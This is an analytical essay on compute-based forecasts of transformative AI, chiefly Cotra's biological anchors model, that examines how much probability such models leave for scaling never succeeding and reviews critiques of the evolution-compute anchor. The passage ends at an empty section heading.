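# The Probability That Scaling Current Machine-Learning Methods Never Reaches Transformative AI

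## How compute models turn FLOP into dates, and where "never" enters

Compute-based models estimate when transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution, will arrive. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system and how much developers will be able to put into one training run in each coming year, then finds the first year in which they can reach the required amount. Ajeya Cotra (2020) built the best-known compute-based model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, and most later ones borrow its structure. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND survey drafted mostly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the central estimates of these models in the 2030s.

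The approach works smoothly only if some amount of computation is enough, but perhaps no amount anyone could ever buy would turn current machine-learning methods into transformative AI. Every forecaster has to assign that possibility a probability, even if it is zero, and that probability limits how high the forecast can go by 2050, 2100 or any other date.

### Requirement and supply

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Cotra estimates that training AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, took about 10^23 FLOP. Numbers this large are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a run of 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude larger than AlphaStar's.

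The compute requirement is the least compute needed to train transformative AI with the algorithms of a given year, which for Cotra is 2020. Nobody knows this number, so forecasters represent it with a probability distribution. Cotra said in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) that hers spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

Compute supply is the most compute a developer could put into a single run in a given year. It is the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. For example, a developer who spends $1 billion at 10^18 FLOP per dollar gets 10^27 physical FLOP. If researchers have found algorithms since the reference year that get the same result from a tenth of the computation, the run is equivalent to 10^28 FLOP in the reference year's terms. This adjusted figure is the run's effective compute.

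Some forecasters model better algorithms as reducing the compute that training requires, and others model them as increasing the effective supply of compute. The two are equivalent. Let R be the compute required with the reference year's algorithms, C(t) the physical compute available in year t, and A(t) the factor by which algorithmic efficiency has improved since the reference year. Training becomes possible when R/A(t) ≤ C(t), or equivalently when R ≤ A(t)·C(t). The right-hand side of the second inequality is the effective supply, S(t).

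Let F(x) be the probability that the requirement is x or less. The cumulative probability that transformative AI has become affordable by year t is then F(S(t)).

In a made-up case, a forecaster spreads the probability for the compute requirement evenly, in orders of magnitude, between 10^28 and 10^38 FLOP. Supply starts at 10^28 and grows tenfold every two years. After ten years it reaches 10^33, halfway across the range, so the cumulative probability is 50 percent. After twenty years it is 100 percent.

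The dates these models produce are very sensitive to how fast the supply of effective compute grows. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports John Crox's 2025 comparison of the early models with data from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in computing. Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to it assumed that effective compute grows about 3.6 times a year. Epoch's figure is 10.7 times, the product of 3.6 for physical compute and 3.0 for algorithms. A gap of ten orders of magnitude closes in eighteen years at the slower rate and in under ten at the faster one. When Crox put the new numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate for artificial general intelligence moved from 2043 to 2030.

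Changing the supply forecasts can also lower the probability. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, kept Cotra's requirement distribution but used supply forecasts from a 2022 tournament of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. The probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46 percent to about 20, and by 2100 from about 78 percent to about 60.

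Most models treat S(t) as a single curve, so all the uncertainty is in F. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, thought this made Cotra's model overconfident. A forecaster who is unsure of the supply can instead average F(S(t)) over the possible curves. S(t) also usually flattens. Epoch AI's explainer of Cotra's model describes a cap on spending at 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP, and price improvements that level off after about six orders of magnitude. Supply in such a model therefore has a maximum, S_max.

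### Four places to put the doubt

In the made-up case the forecast reached 100 percent because the forecaster had assumed that some amount between 10^28 and 10^38 FLOP would do. Dropping that assumption gives the general formula:

P(t) = (1 − q)·F(S(t)) + q·G(t)

The never mass, q, is the probability the forecaster explicitly assigns to current methods failing at any attainable level of compute. F now describes the compute requirement only in the remaining cases. G(t) is the probability, if current methods fail, that someone reaches transformative AI by year t with a new method.

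If G is zero, P(t) can never exceed 1 − q, because F can never exceed one. With q at 20 percent, the made-up forecast reaches 40 percent after ten years and 80 percent after twenty, and stays there however much the supply of compute grows. The factor 1 − q also lowers the probability at every earlier date, so the forecast passes 50 percent after twelve and a half years instead of ten. If q is above one half, the forecast never reaches 50 percent and the model has no median date. Cotra's model is of this type, and sets aside ten percent for a case in which transformative AI does not arrive this century.

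The forecast reaches its ceiling of 1 − q only if compute supply eventually covers the full range of F. If supply stops growing at S_max, the forecast's highest value is (1 − q)·F(S_max).

Alternatively, the forecaster can state no q and stretch F far to the right, so that the probability above roughly 10^40 FLOP stands for whatever difficulties the model leaves out. This tail acts like probability of "never" as long as supply stays below it, but it can erode. If algorithms improve by five orders of magnitude, a requirement of 10^42 FLOP falls to 10^37, which may be within reach, whereas an infinite requirement would stay infinite. Supply can also catch up. If the forecaster adopts the faster growth rate of 10.7 times a year and forgets the caps, supply goes from 10^28 to 10^40 in under twelve years. Probability that was meant to represent deep doubt about the whole approach then becomes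 probability of arrival, without any argument that the doubt was mistaken.

A forecaster can also handle doubt about algorithms separately from the compute calculation, by estimating the probability a that adequate algorithms will exist. The forecast is then a·F(S(t)). This is the general formula with q = 1 − a and G at zero, so it has the same kind of ceiling. But the question about algorithms usually comes with a deadline, so a can rise as the deadline moves later, whereas a fixed q cannot fall. This method also risks double counting. F has to describe the compute requirement given that adequate algorithms exist. If the forecaster has already put more probability in F's upper tail out of worry that the algorithms may not be good enough, multiplying by a counts that worry twice.

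The remaining treatment, renormalisation, removes the possibility of "never", along with any chance of arrival after a chosen period. The forecaster picks the period, say up to 2100, and divides every probability within it by the period's total, so that they sum to one. In the made-up case with q at 20 percent and a period of twenty years, this removes the 20 points of "never" and raises the ten-year figure from 40 percent back to 50.

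Leaving out "never" is harmless when the forecaster labels the result as conditional. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) gives about a 50 percent chance that takeoff lasts less than three years, measured from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Davidson states that this estimate is conditional on artificial general intelligence arriving by 2100, which is a sensible condition for a question about speed. It is an error to read a conditional distribution of dates as the probability that transformative AI arrives at all.

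Renormalisation can also happen by accident. Cotra cut off the low end of her distributions because she reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. Her plotting software then rescaled each trimmed curve to an area of one. This hid the fact that one of her hypotheses had lost about 30 percent of its probability, so she had to lower that hypothesis's weight to account for the loss. At the high end, she added an arbitrary "dummy distribution" to the chart to stand for requirements beyond all her estimates, because the software would otherwise have spread the missing probability over everything else. The dummy distribution looks like a catch-all tail but does not affect the dates.

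### Three different claims

People who say that scaling "won't get there" may mean any of three things, and the formula helps to keep them apart.

They may mean that current methods cannot produce transformative AI at any scale, so that R is infinite. Cotra describes how this could happen. Developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts their parameters step by step to reduce errors. There may be so many bad stopping points that training always gets stuck at one, however large the network.

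Or they may mean that current methods would work, but only at a scale nobody will attain, so that R is finite and larger than S_max. In Cotra's examples, the model might have to be many orders of magnitude larger than the human brain, or need vastly more training experience per parameter than she assumed. (She offers both stories as reasons why the requirement might exceed one of her higher estimates, and sees no strong case for being confident in either.)

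Both claims belong in q, because q concerns attainable compute, and up to any given date they produce the same forecast. But news about compute should affect them differently. Larger budgets, cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms cannot help a method that fails at every scale, but they can make an unattainable scale attainable. A forecaster who learns that effective compute is growing 10.7 times a year, rather than 3.6 times, should therefore ask what this implies for S_max. If the caps rise with the growth rate, q should fall, but if the world only reaches the same caps sooner, q should not change.

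The third claim is that transformative AI never arrives by any route. A large q is not enough for this, because G(t) must also stay at zero forever, which few people on either side of the argument believe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, criticised Cotra's dates as too late partly because he expects other routes to emerge. As Alexander reports the argument, if deep learning were not going to produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find some other paradigm first. This argument supports a large G, and someone could accept it whether they put q at 10 percent or 60 percent. Cotra partly agrees. According to Epoch AI's explainer, she holds that her model understates the probability for distant dates, since by then the field will probably have found paths that do not rely on scaling 2020 methods. Holden Karnofsky, in *Reply to Eliezer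 on Biological Anchors*, objects that much of Yudkowsky's critique concerns the link between the compute estimates and a forecaster's overall view of the date, and that the original report did not assume the link Yudkowsky attacks.

Hadshar's comparison shows that a model's output can differ greatly from a forecaster's overall view. With the superforecasters' supply figures, Cotra's model gives about 35 percent by 2070, but the median superforecaster, asked directly, gave 3.75 percent. The gap does not measure the probability they put on never, because the survey defined transformative AI as world GDP growing more than 15 percent in a year, the forecasters never supplied their own requirement distribution, and some of them may not have believed in the model.

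### What counts as a current method

The formula puts new methods in G and better versions of old methods in S. In practice the line between them is a matter of judgement, and moving it changes q.

Cotra distinguishes steady algorithmic progress from "breakthrough" progress, which would take the training of a transformative model from impossible to broadly feasible. She based the steady part mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They re-ran six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer, a halving every 16 months. This ratio can be calculated only because AlexNet had already reached the target. If an old algorithm fails at every scale, it has no FLOP count to compare with the new one's. So a measured efficiency trend, however steep, does not show how often researchers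 make the impossible feasible.

Once a forecaster multiplies supply by an efficiency trend, "current methods" means the algorithms of the reference year plus every improvement the forecaster is willing to treat as ordinary progress, including improvements nobody has thought of yet. Test-time compute, the practice of letting a model use much more computation while it works on an answer, became important around 2024. Alexander regards it as a kink in the trend and not as a new paradigm, so on his view the 2020 methods are still going and q is still an open question. A stricter forecaster could say that the 2020 methods needed outside help and attribute that help to G. The two could agree about every date and still report quite different values of q.

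A growth rate of 3.0 times a year for algorithms already includes the gains from clever ideas people had during the years measured, so a forecaster who extrapolates that rate and then adds a generous G for clever ideas counts some of them twice. A forecaster can instead freeze the algorithms at the reference year and let supply grow only through money and hardware, but then q has to be larger, since it must cover every case in which the frozen algorithms fall short. Moving the reference year from 2020 to 2026 adds six years of inventions to "current methods", so a forecaster can report a smaller q without changing any of their expectations about the future.

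## Cotra's biological anchors (2020): ten percent beyond every estimate

Cotra defines "2020 algorithms" fairly generously, including whatever researchers could design with another two to five years of work. She based her hypotheses about how much computation those algorithms would need on biological quantities that might be about the right size, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. She calls these quantities biological anchors.

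The report is over 200 pages long with its appendices. Cotra announced it in *Draft report on AI timelines*, where she described the numbers as "very much in flux". She argues for the ten percent, the probability that the requirement is larger than any of her hypotheses predicts, in about a page.

### The six hypotheses

Cotra's hypothesis with the lowest compute requirement starts from a human lifetime. If a brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second, it does 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. Neural networks learn much less efficiently than children do (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, processed about a hundred lifetimes' worth of reading in training), so she set the median requirement a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. She then reduced the probability on amounts that companies could already afford, which raised the median to 10^28. Her hypothesis with the highest requirement starts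 from all the computation animal brains have performed since the first neurons evolved, which she estimates at about 10^41 FLOP.

For the four hypotheses in between she uses a formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. K·P^α is the number of data points the model has to train on, so larger models need more data. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse.

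She sets F at 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in a human brain. H is her biggest source of uncertainty. Anything from one second to several years seems plausible to her, so she divides the range among three neural network hypotheses: short horizons (one second to 17 minutes), medium horizons (17 minutes to about twelve days) and long horizons (typically about a year). In one of her examples, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8. With those values and a horizon of one year, or 3 × 10^7 seconds, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points and training takes about 2 × 10^38 FLOP, close to her median of 10^38 for long horizons.

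Her argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Humans got that ability through natural selection, which took roughly a generation to favour one brain over another, and training a model might require equally slow feedback. But human trainers can avoid the wait by rewarding behaviour that they expect to have good results later, and developers can build long decisions out of short steps of reasoning that a model learns quickly. Cotra says that much of the disagreement over dates among the people she has talked to comes from their intuitions about whether training needs long horizons.

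The genome hypothesis keeps the long horizon but cuts the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched over compact genomes that code for large brains, and researchers might do something similar. Cotra doubts this because it implies that training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as fast as a person does would have cost about $2 million in 2020. Her ordinary neural network estimate is $200 million. Researchers had tried to achieve this kind of fast learning with little success, which fits the higher estimate better.

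| Hypothesis | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Long-horizon network | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| Larger than all of these | none | 10% | 100% |

(Epoch AI's explainer has the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round, which leaves the total for the three network hypotheses at 65 percent.)

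Cotra first set the never probability, the ten percent for "larger than all of these" at the bottom of the table, and then fitted the six hypotheses' weights around it. She put 80 percent on the long-horizon hypothesis or one requiring less compute, which left 10 percent for evolution. She then divided weight among the hypotheses requiring less compute than long horizons, which left 15 percent for long horizons.

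### Her reasons for ten percent

Cotra would also regard 25 percent as defensible. She does not see how anyone would defend 50 percent or more, though she says she may be missing arguments.

The ten percent concerns amounts of computation, not methods. If researchers trained a transformative model with 10^35 FLOP, using a technique Cotra never imagined, she would count that as one of her hypotheses being correct. The ten percent also has no sharp lower boundary. The evolution hypothesis, which Cotra gives a 10 percent weight, is a wide distribution with its median at 10^41 FLOP, so about half of that weight lies above 10^41. On her numbers, the probability that training takes more than 10^41 FLOP is therefore at least 15 percent.

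Her main evidence is that machine learning has matched some products of evolution with a tiny fraction of the computation. Evolution strongly selected animals for recognising objects and controlling their movements, and neural networks now do both. She estimates that the brains of all the animals alive at one time performed more computation in a second than AlphaStar's whole training run did. If machine learning were as inefficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like creatures with neurons. This is good evidence that gradient descent is more efficient than evolution at producing the abilities that both have produced. It is weaker evidence about abilities that no network had clearly shown in 2020, which Cotra says include learning new skills quickly.

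She also thinks researchers could easily use less computation than evolution did. The carrying capacity of the environment determined how many animals were alive at once, which was probably far more than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, and researchers could design cleaner ones. These points make it less likely that training needs more computation than evolution used, but they have less to do with her other worry, that gradient descent might get stuck at a bad stopping point whatever the scale.

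In her last argument, Cotra doubts that even specialists could justify confidence that a run on the evolution hypothesis would fail, and she thinks most of them have never considered the question. Such a run would be almost twenty orders of magnitude larger than anything a developer could reasonably afford in 2020, with room for a model more than 10^8 times larger than the models of the day. Someone very pessimistic about machine learning could accept the evolution hypothesis without changing their mind about anything else. The argument is strong against being 90 percent sure of failure and nearly as strong against being 90 percent sure of success, so it supports the upper part of her range at least as well as it supports ten percent.

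Cotra separately defends her 80 percent probability that the training requirement is no higher than the long-horizon estimate. She describes the long-horizon hypothesis as a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side, because it assumes a model ten times larger than the brain and no shortcuts in training. For the requirement to be higher, either training methods would have to hit some fundamental limit or her numbers would have to be far too small. She notes that her framework predicts 2020 models to be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, which "does not seem obviously inconsistent" with what people observed. This is a weak test, since there is no agreed way to compare a language model with a bee. She accepts that someone could lower the 80 percent to about one third, but not much further.

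### Why the forecast stops at 78 percent

Cotra assumes that transformative AI will not arrive this century if the 2020 requirement is larger than the evolution hypothesis predicts. She calls this assumption somewhat conservative, meaning that it errs towards late dates. Her dates would be the same whether she drew the dummy distribution at 10^50 FLOP or at 10^500. In the general formula, q is 10 percent, G(t) is zero until 2100, and the ceiling is 90 percent.

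The forecast stays below 90 percent through 2100. Epoch AI gives the model's results as about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's 2022 review of the report, rounds the last figure to almost 80. Of the 22 points missing in 2100, ten are the probability the model places beyond all six hypotheses' estimates. The other twelve fall within the six hypotheses, in cases where no developer can afford the training run by then.

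Those twelve points come from the limits on supply. Cotra caps hardware price-performance at 10^24 FLOP per dollar and spending at 1 percent of GDP, which she assumes grows 3 percent a year. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so the spending cap in 2100 would be about $2.2 trillion, enough to buy around 2 × 10^36 FLOP. She also caps algorithmic progress separately for each hypothesis, at a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, 1,000 for medium horizons, 10,000 for long horizons and 100,000 for evolution.

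If training needs what the evolution hypothesis predicts, a developer in 2100 can therefore afford at most about 2 × 10^41 effective FLOP, twice the median requirement. That covers a little over half of the hypothesis's probability and leaves four or five of its ten percentage points unaffordable. Under the long-horizon hypothesis, the maximum is 2 × 10^40, or 200 times the median, but the distribution is wide enough that part of its upper tail is still unaffordable, as is a smaller part of the medium-horizon hypothesis. These unaffordable portions probably account for most of the twelve points.

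More time would not raise the probability much. If FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years from 4 × 10^17 in 2025, it reaches its cap in the late 2070s. Spending reaches its own cap decades earlier and then grows only as fast as the economy. After both caps apply, the supply of compute takes 78 years to grow tenfold. Epoch AI lists the model's 90 percent date as later than 2100, and on these assumptions it would be much later.

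One entry in the spreadsheet does not fit this account. In the version that uses the superforecasters' supply figures, the probability that the requirement exceeds every hypothesis falls from 10 percent in 2025 to 3 percent in 2100. The tournament's questions did not cover this probability, so Cotra probably chose the 3 percent herself. It looks like an allowance for "breakthrough" progress. If so, the fall implies a 70 percent chance of such a breakthrough over those 75 years, or about 1.6 percent a year.

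That conflicts with the flat statement that nothing arrives in this case before 2100. If the calculation uses the falling figure, the ceiling in 2100 is 97 percent, and the unaffordable part of the six hypotheses is 19 points instead of 12. The published 78 percent could come from either version. The difference matters most to people who want to reuse the model with faster growth in supply, because the forecast would rise towards the ceiling.

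Changing the probability assigned to never rescales the other probabilities. If Cotra had chosen 25 percent and kept the other weights in proportion, the model would give about a 65 percent chance of transformative AI by 2100 and 39 percent by 2050. At 50 percent, a level she could not see how to defend, it would give about 43 percent by 2100 and no median date.

The low figure Cotra accepts for long horizons lowers the forecast almost as much, even with the probability of never unchanged. Suppose someone puts only one third on the long-horizon hypothesis or those that need less computation, and still allows ten percent for never. The evolution hypothesis then gets 57 percent, of which only a bit more than half is affordable in 2100, so the forecast for that year is roughly 60 percent. Two forecasters can agree on ten percent for never and differ by almost twenty points about the century,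 purely because they disagree about how much probability to put on finite requirements near the limit of what anyone can buy.

All of these are probabilities that the computation becomes affordable. Cotra told a reader that turning these into probabilities of transformative AI takes judgement, because there may be other bottlenecks and other paths to it.

### The variants and the 2022 update

Cotra published conservative and aggressive sets of inputs alongside her best guess. The median date is 2040 with the aggressive inputs, about 2052 with the best guess, and 2090 with the conservative inputs. Much of the aggressive shift comes from giving the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses a combined weight of 50 percent, up from 25 percent in the best guess. Because the conservative inputs still give a median date, even they put the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI below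 the 50 percent line Cotra draws.

Changing only the supply inputs can move the 2100 figure further than these discussions of weights suggest. The model gives about 71 percent by 2100 with the most aggressive supply inputs Hadshar took from the superforecasters, and about 31 percent with the most conservative.

Karnofsky finds the range of variants reassuring. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for setting limits on timelines. On this reading it matters less which hypothesis is right, because developers will probably be able to afford even the long-horizon and evolution levels of computation this century. The ten percent is then the probability that the upper limit fails. For the evolution hypothesis, however, that judgment depends on Cotra's allowance for algorithmic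 progress. Physical computation in 2100 comes to about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, almost five orders of magnitude below the hypothesis's median, and the 100,000-fold algorithmic gain only just closes the gap.

In 2022 Cotra revised her personal forecast for transformative AI to 35 percent by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. A reader pointed out that this implies almost 4 percent a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1 percent a year in the 2040s, which seemed a steep drop. She answered that spending on training was growing very fast from a low base and could not keep doing so. By the 2040s or 2050s developers would already be spending tens of billions of dollars on training, and further increases would come slowly. She had not thought through exactly how the numbers should fall, but the same flattening in the supply of compute produces the twelve missing percentage points in her model.

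The update gives no separate probability that transformative AI never arrives. The 40 percent left after 2050 covers both late arrival and no arrival, so her figures are compatible with any probability of never from zero to 40 percent. If she kept the ten percent, the chance of never would rise as time passed without transformative AI. If it had still not arrived by 2050, that chance would be ten percent divided by the remaining 40 percent, or 25 percent.

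### Roodman's objection to averaging the hypotheses

David Roodman, who reviewed an early version of the report in April 2020, objected that Cotra combines her hypotheses by taking a weighted average of distributions that contradict one another. If short horizons are enough, the long-horizon estimate is wrong, and vice versa. Roodman grants that averaging is pragmatic and humble, but he thinks it throws away information, because all the distributions are meant to estimate the same quantity. The standard way to combine uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions point by point and rescale the result to a total of one.

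The two procedures give very different answers. Suppose a short-horizon estimate is centred on 10^31 FLOP and a long-horizon estimate on 10^38, and both are bell curves of equal width on a logarithmic scale. Averaging them gives a distribution with a hump near each centre. Multiplying them gives a single, narrower hump halfway between, at about 3 × 10^34, where neither estimate put much probability. Roodman finds this less strange than it looks, because the middle value is the least unlikely given both estimates.

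Most readers who discussed the review disagreed with him. They argued that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first affordable transformative model will be like. Cotra gives each some probability of being true, so they should be averaged. Multiplying would be right if each anchor were an independent measurement of the same quantity. The readers' account of what Cotra was doing seems more accurate.

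Neither side mentioned that the choice between averaging and multiplying the distributions affects the probability of never. Multiplying gives zero probability to any outcome that one of the distributions rules out. All six hypotheses give zero probability to the case in which no amount of computation is enough, so multiplying them would eliminate that case, and rescaling would raise the ceiling to 100 percent. Averaging lets Cotra add a seventh possibility and give it a weight.

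Roodman wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks, not to multiply mechanically. He came to favour a single framework with two levels of training. One level is the training of an individual network, which corresponds to an animal's learning during its life. The other is the search over designs, which corresponds to AI researchers' experiments or to evolution. His criticism does not address the size of the ten percent.

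### The 2026 retrospectives

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander concludes that Cotra's structure was largely right but that her dates were about twenty years late, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. He does not discuss the ten percent. He observes that most forecasts now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that people who give later dates tend to expect the current paradigm to fail. In 2020 a forecaster could reach a late date just by expecting slow growth in computation. If Alexander is right about the current debate, a forecaster who wants a late date now has to argue for a high probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI, or for a computation requirement near the top of Cotra's range.

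Alexander also defends the choice of anchors, arguing that the high and low ones cancel out, so keeping only the human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the model's estimates. That is plausible for the median date, but it cannot hold for the probability of transformative AI by 2100. By then, the compute required under the low anchors has been affordable for decades, so those anchors have no more probability to add. Nothing offsets the high anchors and the ten percent placed beyond every estimate, which can only lower the figure.

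Alexander is less sure about the horizons themselves. METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, had found systems handling tasks that take people hours. Since those systems were not transformative, he treats a horizon of seconds as ruled out. He thinks a horizon of years is unlikely because most human projects take less time or can be divided into parts. The comparison with Cotra is loose, since her horizon describes how much experience it takes to judge a change during training, while METR measures what the finished system can do. If the comparison holds, a forecaster might drop the short-horizon hypothesis and spread its 20 percentage points proportionally over the remaining cases. The probability assigned to scaling never being enough would then rise from 10 to 12.5 percent. Finding that the requirement is higher than the low-compute hypotheses predicted is mild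 evidence for every case with a higher requirement, including the one where no amount of compute is enough.

Cotra's caps also limit the effect of his main correction. At the measured rate of algorithmic progress, a factor of 3.0 a year, a 100-fold gain takes about four years and a 100,000-fold gain about ten and a half, so algorithms would reach all of Cotra's caps for the century by the mid-2030s. Updating the growth rates but not the caps gives earlier dates and the same 78 percent in 2100. Raising the caps as well moves the forecast towards its ceiling of 90 percent, or 97 percent if the never mass shrinks as the spreadsheet entry suggests. The higher the caps, the more of the remaining doubt comes from the never mass, which Cotra defended in a page and the retrospective leaves out.

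One critic replied that Alexander had been too kind and that test-time compute was exactly the sort of shift Yudkowsky had predicted. The critic estimated that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the last, and yet progress sped up. Another reader answered that test-time compute soon costs more than hiring people, so it is a one-off gain that leaves the scaling trends much as they were.

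The critic also objects more broadly to the method. Rough estimates work when each step is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel. A chain of five such steps should end up wrong by a factor of about five. But if one step is off by a factor of infinity, so is the answer, and averaging several anchors does not help if the process that produced them no longer reflects reality. The critic's example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for most of the computation.

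This complaint is closer to what the ten percent covers than anything in Alexander's essay, since Cotra set the ten percent aside for the possibility that the requirement is off by a factor of infinity. But the critic never mentions the ten percent and doesn't estimate how likely such an error is. Someone persuaded by the complaint would have reason to assign a higher probability to scaling never reaching transformative AI, but also to distrust any particular figure for it. The critic draws neither conclusion, and sides with Yudkowsky on the dates.

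## Whether evolution's compute is an upper bound

Forecasters often group all compute requirements above about 10^40 FLOP together, because little is known about what a training run that large would do. The largest computation with a relevant known result is the evolution of human intelligence, which Cotra puts at about 10^41 FLOP. If developers would never need much more than that, forecasters should put little probability on higher requirements, and most of that probability should represent the chance that scaling never reaches transformative AI. If developers might need much more, there is no obvious point at which to cut off the distribution.

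### Deriving 10^41

Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons evolved by the computation that all animal brains perform per second. She dates the first neurons to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. She bases the second factor on animals alive today. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes, tiny worms with very few neurons, are alive at any time. She assumes 10^21 of them at 10^4 FLOP per second each, or 10^25 FLOP per second in total.

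10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Seven billion human brains, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, now perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, almost as much as all nematodes. But large brains were far rarer for nearly all of evolutionary history, so Cotra treats the nematode as the average ancestor.

The conversion from neurons to FLOP is the least certain step. Ahuja and Schmidt's 2023 review of the criticisms, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, notes that published estimates for the human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. If the figure for a worm is off by a similar factor, the estimate of evolution's total compute is too.

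### Two arguments for the bound

One argument is that evolution has already produced intelligence, so a developer with enough computation could run it again without a theory of intelligence or a better algorithm. Transformative AI would then require more computation than evolution used only if the rerun failed.

Cotra expects the architectures and training algorithms that researchers design to be at least about as efficient as natural selection. Researchers would not need to rerun evolution, because they should be able to find some way of using 10^41 FLOP that works as well as natural selection did.

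Literally rerunning evolution has a precedent, but the developer would have to provide everything evolution already had, including a planet. Cotra's version removes that requirement but has no precedent, because nobody has tried the method that would use the 10^41 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt observe that critics of the evolution estimate rarely make clear which version they are attacking.

### The cost of a world

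A brain's activity depends on what it senses, so a developer who reruns evolution has to simulate the environment as well as the neurons. The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised this objection in 2022 and offered two reference points. A computer that can run Minecraft performs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, and one that simulates the Earth's atmosphere performs about 4 × 10^13. Over 10^16 seconds, these come to 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, far less than the 10^41 estimated for the neurons. But neither simulation includes 10^21 worms that feed, move and compete, so these figures may understate the compute needed to simulate the environment.

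A reader of Sempere's post considered a developer who uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP on the environment for every simulated second, less than half the compute used for the brains. Spread over the Earth's surface of 5 × 10^14 square metres, this gives every ten-by-ten-metre square about 10^12 FLOP per second, roughly the output of a good graphics card. That is probably enough for detailed physics. If every nematode needed its own detailed environment, at 10^11 FLOP per second each, the total would rise by seven orders of magnitude to 10^48 FLOP. The reader doubted that the worms matter much. Ahuja and Schmidt are less sure which organisms can be left out, because microorganisms with no prospect of becoming intelligent have strongly influenced the species that did.

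Cotra had considered the problem and thought that running the model would probably take more computation than running its environment. Supplying text and images takes almost no computation, and game-playing agents use about as much as the game engines they play in. This view is reasonable for her lower hypotheses, under which training would look much like today's. It is harder to defend for evolution, though one of Sempere's readers suggested that a training run on that scale might consist of playing fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

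The blogger Meandering Moose took the objection to its limit by estimating the compute needed to simulate evolution at the molecular level. Simulating ten billion people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, for 10^16 seconds would take 10^60 FLOP if each atom needed one FLOP per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think this estimate is much too low in one respect, because atoms interact and the compute required grows faster than their number. They also see no justification for the factor of a million, and doubt that every atom in every human mattered. With such large errors in both directions, the estimate mainly shows that the answer depends on how detailed the simulation has to be.

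Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's model, adds that the simulated animals need bodies that connect their brains to the world. She also argues that evolution searched a much wider range of brain designs than 2020 algorithms allow, including networks with complicated feedback and networks that change shape during life. She doesn't estimate how much compute the bodies or the wider search would require.

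Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on Sempere's numbers by finding the simplest world in which intelligence could evolve. They gave up after about fifteen hours, partly because simplifying the world weakens the reason for using evolution's compute as a bound. That total is appealing because a process that succeeded actually used that much. An estimate that shrinks the planet, skips the quiet periods and leaves out organisms considered irrelevant depends instead on guesses about what evolution could have done without.

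Simulating the environment also affects whether anyone could ever run the computation. The 100,000-fold algorithmic gain that brings 10^41 FLOP near reach in Cotra's model is based on a trend in neural networks. One of Sempere's readers argued that the compute needed to simulate an environment might not fall as fast. The reader who had worked out the budget found this plausible but thought it could also fall faster. If it does not fall at all, that reader's 4 × 10^24 FLOP per simulated second adds up to 4 × 10^40 FLOP, about 20,000 times the physical computation that Cotra's assumptions allow in 2100. Simulating the environment could therefore put the run out of reach even though it hardly changes the requirement in 2020 terms.

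### One lucky planet

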